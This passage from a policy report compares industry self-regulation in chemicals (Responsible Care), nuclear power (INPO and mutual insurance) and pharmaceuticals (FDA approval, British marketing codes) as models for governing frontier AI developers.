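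Like the scoring of the White House commitments, the index can penalise a company for keeping a good safeguard secret. It can also reward an impressive document that staff ignore. The institute chooses the indicators and the panel, and it has strong views about which dangers matter most. Readers cannot see those choices in a single letter grade. But the institute publishes the evidence alongside the grades, so a reader who cares more about current harms than existential safety can weigh the results differently.

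Campaigners can achieve more when an official has the power to act on their complaint. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a restructuring plan that would have ended its non-profit parent's control of the company. It said it had listened to civic leaders and held discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Charities and former employees had urged those two officials, who had legal authority over the restructuring, to intervene.

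### Whose risks come first

The public tends to worry about dangers that companies' lists of thresholds omit. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 56% were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. About seven in ten adults were highly concerned about the misuse of personal information, and 55% of both groups were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI.

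A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025 found that 71% feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that someone could use it to cause political chaos. Four months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks before each major release.

Developers have good reasons not to follow the polls alone. Few people know enough biology to judge whether a model makes a pathogen easier to build, and some of the relevant evidence is secret. A survey measures how many people worry about something, which is a poor guide to how bad it could be. Developers can also test a model for hacking ability before release, but its effect on jobs depends on what thousands of employers later do with it.

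But expertise cannot settle how to weigh one harm against another. A biologist can estimate the chance that a model will help cause an epidemic, but that gives her no special standing to decide how much unemployment or loss of privacy society should accept. The experts in Pew's survey may worry less about jobs partly because they expect to keep their own. OpenAI's five criteria also contain value judgements, and they would probably exclude a gradual rise in unemployment however much harm it did.

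Under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, specialists would estimate the risks and public interest groups would argue about priorities. The embedded evaluators have some of the access those groups would need, but they represent no one outside the company. None of their published assignments covers jobs or privacy.

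## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Canadian chemical companies wrote safety codes in the 1980s and gave public interest groups a small part in the work by asking environmental and labour advocates to review the drafts. The resulting programme, Responsible Care, had spread to the chemical industries of 45 countries by 2000. It is one of the few self-regulation programmes whose members' results economists have compared with those of companies that stayed out.

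### From a one-page statement to a condition of membership

*Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the programme to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. Members did not have to sign it. A dozen did in 1983, but several others refused, partly because their lawyers feared a judge might use the statement as a standard of care after an accident.

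The larger companies had reason to want every company to take part. When Dow Canada polled people living near its plants, it found that those within six kilometres had their own opinion of Dow, while those further away judged it by the industry's reputation. Dow therefore gained little from running its own plants well. In 1984 another poll showed wide distrust of the industry, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the Canadian association made commitment to the statement a condition of membership. It also hoped to avoid stricter regulation, since the federal government was already reviewing its law on toxic substances.

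Six task forces of experts from member companies then drafted detailed codes. They took each draft to a panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including the environmental and labour advocates, and typically revised it six or seven times. The finished codes had 152 elements, covering a chemical's life from research to disposal.

The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, though King and Lenox date its ratification by members to October 1989. The association made the programme compulsory for members. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper.

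### Who checked the members

| Start | Check | Who did it | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990, United States | Annual self-assessment | The company, with its chief executive's signature | Progress in adopting the codes |
| 1994, Canada | Verification | Industry experts, a member of the advisory panel and a local resident | Compliance with the codes |
| 1996, United States | Voluntary peer review | People from other chemical companies | Whether management systems were in place |
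| 2005, United States | Compulsory certification, renewed every three years | Accredited outside auditors | Management systems at headquarters and plants |

In the first decade, American members reported on themselves and moved, in the association's words, "at the pace that's right for them". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found it had never done so. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited the penalties competitors could impose on one another.

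The main pressure came from other chief executives. In Canada they met every quarter in regional groups to compare progress, and an executive whose company had fallen behind had to admit it to the others. Large companies also taught smaller ones how to control emissions. Moffet and colleagues report that the Canadian association asked one member to leave for not carrying out the required public outreach.

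In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, tested the programme's promise of openness by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about company policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after peer review began, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

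### Whether dirtier companies joined

Since 1987, American law had required factories above a certain size to report their toxic releases. King and Lenox used those reports, the Toxic Release Inventory, to test for adverse selection, in which poor performers join to deflect scrutiny. They studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms, most of them large, took part in Responsible Care. Members owned about a third of the plants. The other firms were the comparison group.

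King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the inventory included both phosgene, a gas once used in war, and food colouring. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would emit in a given year. A plant that emitted more than expected got a positive score, and each firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

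They next used this score and several other characteristics to estimate how likely a firm was to be a member in 1990. The other characteristics included its size, how far it specialised in chemicals and how well known it was, measured by whether business students recognised its name. Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong, and so were firms in dirtier branches of the industry.

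This would be expected if companies were using the programme to disguise poor performance, but there are more innocent explanations. Dirty companies have the most to learn from cleaner ones, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Large and well-known firms also joined more often, probably because a bad industry reputation would harm them more. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms hurried to join later or that clean ones left to protect their reputations.

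### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox measured improvement as the yearly fall in each firm's score between 1990 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap of 0.045 points a year was small compared with the standard deviation of yearly improvement, which was about 0.4 points.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But with that control, they could estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

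They also looked at the years before the programme began. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, by their firm-level estimate, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. Responsible Care may have led non-members to improve by drawing public attention to them, even though its codes did not apply to them.

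Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this evidence too weak to settle the matter. Companies chose whether to join, so any difference between members and non-members might come from whatever led to that choice. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted one of the measures King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years. A plant whose output fell by a fifth was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

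Their method relied on "instruments", which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If this leads Dow to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger hoped to isolate the programme's effect by comparing plants whose membership varied for reasons like this.

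The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution in most tests and increases of 7–9% in some. The method would also give a misleading estimate if Dow responded to the New Jersey rules by moving dirty production to Louisiana. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, which is consistent with King and Lenox's findings.

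### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two economists got a very different result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%.

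Their presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, gives some reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The estimated reduction therefore depends on the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but that is a big difference to infer from a statistical model. The result was significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

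When the economists instead matched members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be worthwhile, because across 1,037 member plants, with average property damage of $26 million per accident, it comes to about seven accidents and $180 million a year.

The two studies point in opposite directions, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its staff and raises its insurance and legal costs. Managers can often reduce the danger by paying more attention to it, and workers have good reason to help. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were not regulated, so a company that released less of them might save nothing. The votes in the five-firm illustration depended on the same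 difference between members' losses and outsiders' losses.

This explanation fits the results, but the economists did not test it directly. King and Lenox offer a second, compatible explanation. Chemical companies set up the programme to protect their shared reputation, and an association can do that by changing what people believe about pollution instead of reducing pollution.

The safety benefit may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. Either the programme had worked mainly for its early members, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

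### What outside certification changed

By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. The American association replaced the old codes with a new management system and required every member to have its system certified by an outside auditor, with the first round due by the end of 2007.

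This met one of the main objections to the programme. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting safety and environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they did not hold its emissions to any limit. The audits promised in the White House Accord have the same gap.

In the finished study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically significant effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

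Neither result proves that certification had no effect. Serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect, and the data end after only two rounds of audits. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Khanna and Vidovic worked on both. Still, anyone who claims that the audits made plants cleaner or safer has to explain why these figures don't show it.

### The industry's reply

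The association answered its critics mainly by pointing to its reforms. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's representative said it had replaced the earlier codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. He also noted that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg that year had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. The objection that King and Lenox's data ended in 1996 was fair, but the reforms were not evidence that the old programme had worked, and the later studies found no measurable benefit from certification.

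The American Chemistry Council still defends the audits. "Don't just take our word for it," it writes in *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, because outside auditors confirm that companies have met the requirements. It also cites results. More than 150 companies took part in 2023, and 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* credits the programme with lower injury rates and a fall in certain emissions. Without a comparison with companies outside the programme, we cannot tell from those figures how much of the improvement is due to Responsible Care. Canadian members, for instance, cut their emissions by 63% between 1992 and 1999, but Moffet and colleagues attribute this partly to legal targets and compulsory reporting.

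King has judged the reformed programme more favourably than these results might suggest. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise, according to a federal report. He also thought effective programmes needed impartial checks, as well as pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

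Some Canadian critics worried more about how the industry used its improved standing. Canada's chemical industry association had long accepted that voluntary programmes need a government willing to regulate, but it increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. It also lobbied against some of the new powers the government wanted over toxic substances. Because the association ran the programme as well as lobbying, any success of the programme also helped its lobbying.

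Researchers could test the American association's claims only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions in the same form. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries. Frontier AI is still one of those industries, because developers' incident reports are not comparable.

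## Nuclear power's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened every American utility with a nuclear plant. The public was unlikely to care which company was at fault, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, tightened its rules for the whole industry. Nine months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

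Joseph Rees based *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of the institute, on well over one hundred interviews. He describes appalling safety before the accident and surprisingly successful self-regulation after it. The title means that each utility's future depended on how carefully the others ran their plants.

Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but they settled for the weaker sanctions of Responsible Care. Nuclear utilities had more to lose, because they needed a federal licence to operate and their reactors were very expensive to build and useless for anything else. Most utilities were also regional monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a plant without losing customers to it.

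The shared danger gave them a reason to hide bad news as well. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. They abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

### Peer review in private

Roughly every two years, a team of institute staff and engineers from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch the operators at work, interview staff and compare what they see with the institute's standards. They report to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, and the institute gives the plant a confidential grade from 1, the best, to 5.

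Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting about INPO's plant evaluations, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face the others. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan but less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

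The institute also runs a system for accrediting each plant's training programmes, and the NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that the plant meets federal training rules. Utilities have a financial reason to belong. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its customers, sells policies only to members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections when it sets premiums.

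The utilities oversee the institute, but they gave it "ample authority" to press any one of them to change, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Claims Journal attributes the institute's success to the chief executives' involvement and to harsh criticism in private, rather than to federal authority, penalties or public embarrassment. The history of Peach Bottom, a plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, suggests that the institute sometimes needed federal authority, penalties and public embarrassment as well.

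### Peach Bottom, 1987–88

For several years before 1987, the institute's reviewers criticised Peach Bottom's operators for lax conduct and its managers for tolerating it. The company's executives heard the criticism but changed little. The reviews were confidential, so people living nearby did not know about them, and the plant kept running.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant earned nothing while it was shut, and the executives needed the NRC's consent to restart it, so they proposed a reorganisation.

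In January 1988 the institute's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a letter calling Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the country. He blamed senior management as well as the operators, and doubted that the reorganisation would solve the problem. He wanted the company's directors to act. The letter reached the NRC and soon became public. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had taken early retirement. The first reactor restarted in 1989, after two years out of service.

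*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Rees for a blunter account of what appears to be the same case. In that version, the institute "orchestrated" the firing of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the NRC.

The institute had known about the problem longer than the regulator had known about the sleeping operators, but it could not make the company act. Its pressure on the board worked only after the NRC had closed the plant. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the White House commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The commission considered the institute as a model for offshore drilling, but he said any new body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

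### Safer plants, and who made them safer

American nuclear plants have become much safer since 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times because something had gone wrong. By the 2000s this happened less than once a year. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

Old insurance premiums give a rough idea of how much the danger has fallen. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, or years of operation by a single reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000, but a 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979, which would have meant about ten serious accidents at the insurers' rate. Insurers may have added a margin for uncertainty, but even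 half that rate would have meant about five.

It is much harder to say how much of this improvement the institute caused. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every American nuclear utility belongs to the institute, so researchers have no comparison group. The NRC also rewrote many of its rules after the accident, and utilities learnt from experience and had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

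People close to the industry disagree about who deserves the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the regulator's interventions with restoring a good safety culture at several plants. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place, who works for the institute, gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" and presents the institute as one of several bodies that helped, along with NEIL. The institute's role at Peach Bottom is easier to establish than its effect on the industry's average, because in that case we know what it asked for and what the company then did.

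Private review and public regulation can fail even when combined. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to close it. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to a report by the agency's inspector general described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. A few months later, workers found a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel, which the institute's reviews had also failed to prevent.

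### What secrecy makes possible

Operators are more willing to admit mistakes to reviewers from other utilities if the admission is kept private. If the reviews were public, lawyers and journalists would read them, and managers would coach their staff on what to say. The institute therefore keeps its grades and plant reports confidential, so the neighbours of a badly rated plant cannot find out its rating.

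In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group within Ralph Nader's organisation Public Citizen, asked the NRC for copies of institute reports that the agency held. The NRC refused, the group sued, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC. The court reasoned that companies would volunteer less information if the government could not keep it confidential.

That argument is plausible, but confidentiality also let executives at Peach Bottom ignore warnings for years. The institute got its way only after its criticism had reached people outside the company. Plant staff would stop being frank with reviewers if the institute exposed plants often, but the worst executives would have little to fear if it never did. The institute therefore has to keep a promise of secrecy that nearly everyone trusts, but be willing to break it in an extreme case.

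Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the NRC relies too heavily on the institute. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined whether the agency was using the institute's evaluations in place of its own oversight. The NRC and the institute still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the official account of American nuclear safety that other countries review. Such cooperation doesn't necessarily mean regulatory capture. The NRC publishes its own inspection reports, but outsiders can't compare them with the institute's to see whether the agency missed or softened something.

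The blogger Devanney has nearly the opposite complaint. He argues that the institute focuses only on preventing a release of radiation and has no way to weigh safety against cost, or against the harm done by other sources of electricity. He notes that its chief executive gave Congress 36 pages of testimony in 2019 without mentioning cost. Too much caution can do harm if it leads people to burn more coal, and an association of nuclear operators is badly placed to weigh the risks of nuclear power against those of coal for society.

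### How a mutual insurer can act as a regulator

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that won't pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. An insurer can counter this moral hazard by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover them or paying for safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that these efforts are most likely to succeed with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit, or even did harm, where pollution was minor and frequent.

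The article finds that mutuals usually prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors. A mutual's customers own it, so they keep the savings when there are fewer accidents, and each has a reason to watch the others. Other insurers can also act as regulators. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies that covers harm to the public, employs nuclear engineers and adds a surcharge for plants that do badly in its inspections.

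In the five-firm illustration, an accident costs the firms 1,000 in total, and a firm that skips the safeguard raises the chance of one by 2 percentage points. If a mutual covers all these losses, it should add a surcharge of 20 for that firm. The safeguard costs only 10, so the firm buys it without a fine or a vote.

A surcharge of 20 is too small to make the firm buy a safeguard that costs 25. But if the law also makes firms pay for the 1,000 of harm to outsiders, and the mutual covers that too, the surcharge rises to 40 and the firm buys the safeguard. An insurer has a direct financial reason to care about outsiders only as far as the law makes its customers liable to them. The surcharge also works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has the safeguard and the firm can't drop its insurance.

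Nuclear history offers only limited support for mutuals. ANI already insured the operator of Three Mile Island against claims by the public, but this did not prevent the accident. Since 1975 federal law had also required all operators to contribute to the cost of a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened, and that prospect did not lead them to regulate themselves effectively. According to the article, this suggests that mutuals and premiums paid in advance work better. But NEIL, the institute, stricter federal rules and the shock of the accident all came at about the same time, so NEIL's separate effect is also hard to isolate.

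### An insurer for frontier AI

The article proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Its author works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. The law would require a few leading developers to each carry about $2 billion or more in cover against specified catastrophes. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or critical infrastructure failure. Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would share the parent's incentives.

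Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such policies. Insurers interviewed for the article suggested annual premiums of 6–10% of the maximum payout for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and the article predicts that the market would fail much beyond $500 million. It therefore recommends that governments encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they don't, threaten to make insurers form a pool like ANI. The developers' engineers could work at the mutual temporarily, as utility staff have done in the nuclear industry.

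Frontier AI meets some of the conditions that helped in nuclear power but lacks others:

| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers that an insurer can inspect closely | Yes | Yes |
| A reason to protect a common reputation | Strong after Three Mile Island | Probably strong, but fierce competition works against it |
| Clear liability for harm to outsiders | Set out in federal law | Unsettled, with few court decisions |
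| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No |
| Risks that insurers can estimate | Partly, through decades of inspections | Poorly, because the technology is new and changes quickly |
| A public authority that can stop operations | The NRC | No US equivalent of a reactor licence |

Legislatures could supply the missing liability rules and make insurance compulsory. Under a negligence rule, a developer usually pays only if it was less careful than the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering every developer would then have little reason to raise the industry's standard, and it might save more money by helping customers fight lawsuits than by preventing accidents. The article argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

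The problem of pricing the risk is harder to fix by law. Insurers have coped fairly well with known dangers they could not measure precisely, such as reactor accidents, but failed with dangers they had not imagined, including an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. They also struggle with deliberate misuse, which is central to developers' own fears about biological weapons and cyber attacks. The article argues that even crude premiums based on the scale of a company's operations would make risky expansion more expensive, and that an insurer could require particular safeguards before offering cover. Both measures would help, but an insurer could not use either to determine which of two similar developers was more dangerous.

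If the law banned developers from operating without insurance, a mutual could force one to stop by refusing to cover it, a power the nuclear institute lacks. But the members would elect the mutual's board, so a developer's rivals could help decide whether it stayed in business. They might be too lenient, because they could need the same leniency later, or they might use safety as an excuse to remove a competitor. Nuclear utilities had less reason to want a rival closed, because they did not gain Peach Bottom's customers when it shut down.

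## Pharmaceuticals: state approval of drugs, industry codes for marketing

An American drug company needs federal approval for each new drug, just as a nuclear utility needs a federal licence to run a reactor. The company must run and pay for the trials used to seek that approval. In Britain and Sweden, the state leaves it largely to the industry's trade associations to police what companies tell doctors about their drugs. A company that answers to a government for its product can therefore answer mainly to its competitors for its advertising.

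### A poisonous medicine that was legal to sell

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients already took safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, as Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). The medicine killed 105 patients, by the count in *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), and many were children with sore throats.

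A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but the law did not require them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. The company first sent telegrams asking for the product back without mentioning that it could kill, and sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted. The company's owner said he did not feel "any responsibility on our part".

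A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress passed it as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The act required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history. A separate law gave the Federal Trade Commission authority over drug advertising, so Congress was already treating drugs and their marketing as separate problems.

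### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A weakness of the 1938 Act was that a manufacturer could sell a drug after 60 days unless FDA officials found a reason to stop it and acted before then.

The William S. Merrell Company hoped to sell thalidomide in the United States, a sedative that doctors elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was more anecdotal than clinical. By 1962, thousands of children abroad had been born with missing or shortened limbs.

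Her refusal did not protect everyone in the United States. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge. The FDA links 17 births of deformed infants in the country to thalidomide. At the time, drug makers routinely sent doctors new medicines to try out on patients.

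Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and extravagant advertising. He now added provisions drafted by the FDA to his bill, and both houses of Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. The new law reversed the default, so a company could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it, and gave the agency 180 days to decide. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, get informed consent from the people they tested it on, and report serious side effects after it went on sale. Congress also gave the FDA control of prescription drug advertising.

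### What counts as proof

The company designs the trials, but it cannot decide what counts as proof that a drug works. FDA regulations call for a clear plan, a suitable control group, a way of assigning patients that minimises bias, and a well-defined measure of how they respond. The agency also expects the company to specify its analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards and present it as the trial's goal.

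For decades the FDA's default was to ask for two such trials. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, who was then the FDA's commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one trial with supporting evidence would usually be enough. The agency issued draft guidance in June, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes in detail. The supporting evidence might come, for example, from trials of related drugs or records of how the disease develops without treatment.

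At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a working drug passes a trial 90% of the time. If the FDA requires one trial, it approves 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones (2.5% of 900), so about one approval in five is a mistake. If it requires a second trial, 81 working drugs pass both and, on average, fewer than one useless drug does. The second trial prevents nearly all the mistaken approvals, but it also rejects nine working drugs and takes more time and money.

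Under the new approach, the supporting evidence has to replace the second trial. The draft guidance acknowledges that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place. Legal experts told STAT it was unclear whether the agency could drop the two-trial standard altogether (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). But the change may be smaller than it sounds, because more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

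### Who pays the reviewers

Drug companies also pay for most of the FDA's work on their applications. Reviews were slow before 1992, when Congress let the agency charge "user fees" to hire more staff. In the 2025 financial year, fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on reviewing drugs, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. A company with a full application paid more than $4.3 million, but most of the fee revenue was due to come from annual charges on drugs already approved.

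The user fees that drug companies pay the FDA buy commitments about response times and meetings, not approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Proposes Lowering Industry User Fees*. The agency pools the fees and must also spend a minimum amount of public funds on reviews.

Critics still think the arrangement leads to regulatory capture. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) argues that it opens the FDA to corporate influence without protecting the agency from politicians. The article links these pressures to approvals of drugs that lacked evidence of effectiveness or missed their trial goals. Such approvals are worrying, but they don't show that the fees were to blame, because patients and politicians also press the agency to approve drugs.

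A single drug company gains little leverage from the fee it pays, because it cannot take its application to a more lenient American agency, whereas an AI developer can choose another evaluator. The drug industry as a whole has more influence, because the law authorising the fees must be renewed every five years. It next expires on 30 September 2027, according to Roll Call's *Targeting FDA user fees would leave agency gutted, experts say* (2025). Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the industry's trade associations. The agency's slides for its *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* exclude policy from these talks. But the two sides do discuss the review process, and a tighter deadline leaves officials less time to pursue their doubts.

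Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has long criticised the fees, and the administration's MAHA Commission has proposed abolishing them, according to National Law Review's *The Cost of Free* (2025). Congress would then have to find about $1.4 billion a year or accept slower reviews. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) defends the fees but stresses that they should supplement public money, and warns that FDA cuts are upsetting that balance. Health policy experts at Yale would keep the fees but change the system to involve the public more, Hayes (2025) reports in *Yale experts urge reforming*. That seems the better remedy, because it addresses the industry's privileged place in the negotiations without taking away the money that pays for reviewers.

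### How a complaint becomes a ruling in Britain

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) has had a marketing code since 1958. It covers advertisements for prescription drugs and companies' dealings with doctors and patient groups. In 1993 the association set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to enforce it.

Anyone can complain, and the authority normally keeps an individual's name confidential. A company complaining about a rival must first try to settle the matter with it directly. One member of the authority's staff then prepares the case and takes no part in the decision. A panel of at least two others decides the case by majority vote, under the rules in PMCPA's *Code of Practice Panel*.

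A company that loses can promise to stop the offending conduct or take the case to an appeal board, where independent members must outnumber those from industry. It also pays a charge for each point it loses. In the mid-2010s this was about €3,600 if the company accepted the ruling and €13,200 if it appealed and lost. The authority raised its charges in January 2024, for the first time in a decade. If a company's complaint against a rival fails, the complainant pays instead.

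Both sides can review the case report before the authority publishes it. For serious breaches, the authority also places advertisements in the professional press, and the appeal board can order an audit or a public reprimand. The association can suspend a member in extreme cases. The process can be slow to start. On 30 June 2026, 65 of the authority's 78 unresolved cases were still waiting for a first decision (PMCPA, *Ongoing cases*, 2026).

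Sweden has a similar system. According to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*, the country's medicines regulator has a legal duty to enforce the marketing rules but in effect delegated the job to the trade association. In the United States, the FDA polices drug promotion directly. The American trade association, PhRMA, also has a marketing code, but it relies on companies' pledges to follow the code rather than on a complaints panel that can charge them.

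### More than one breach a week

Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (2015), collected the British and Swedish rulings from 2004 to 2012:

| | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases ruled in breach | 597 (64%) | 536 (59%) |
| Complaints from drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Complaints from health professionals | 40% | 7% |
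| Complaints from the state medicines regulator | Under 1% | 11% |
| Cases from the code body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |
| Average charges per year, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
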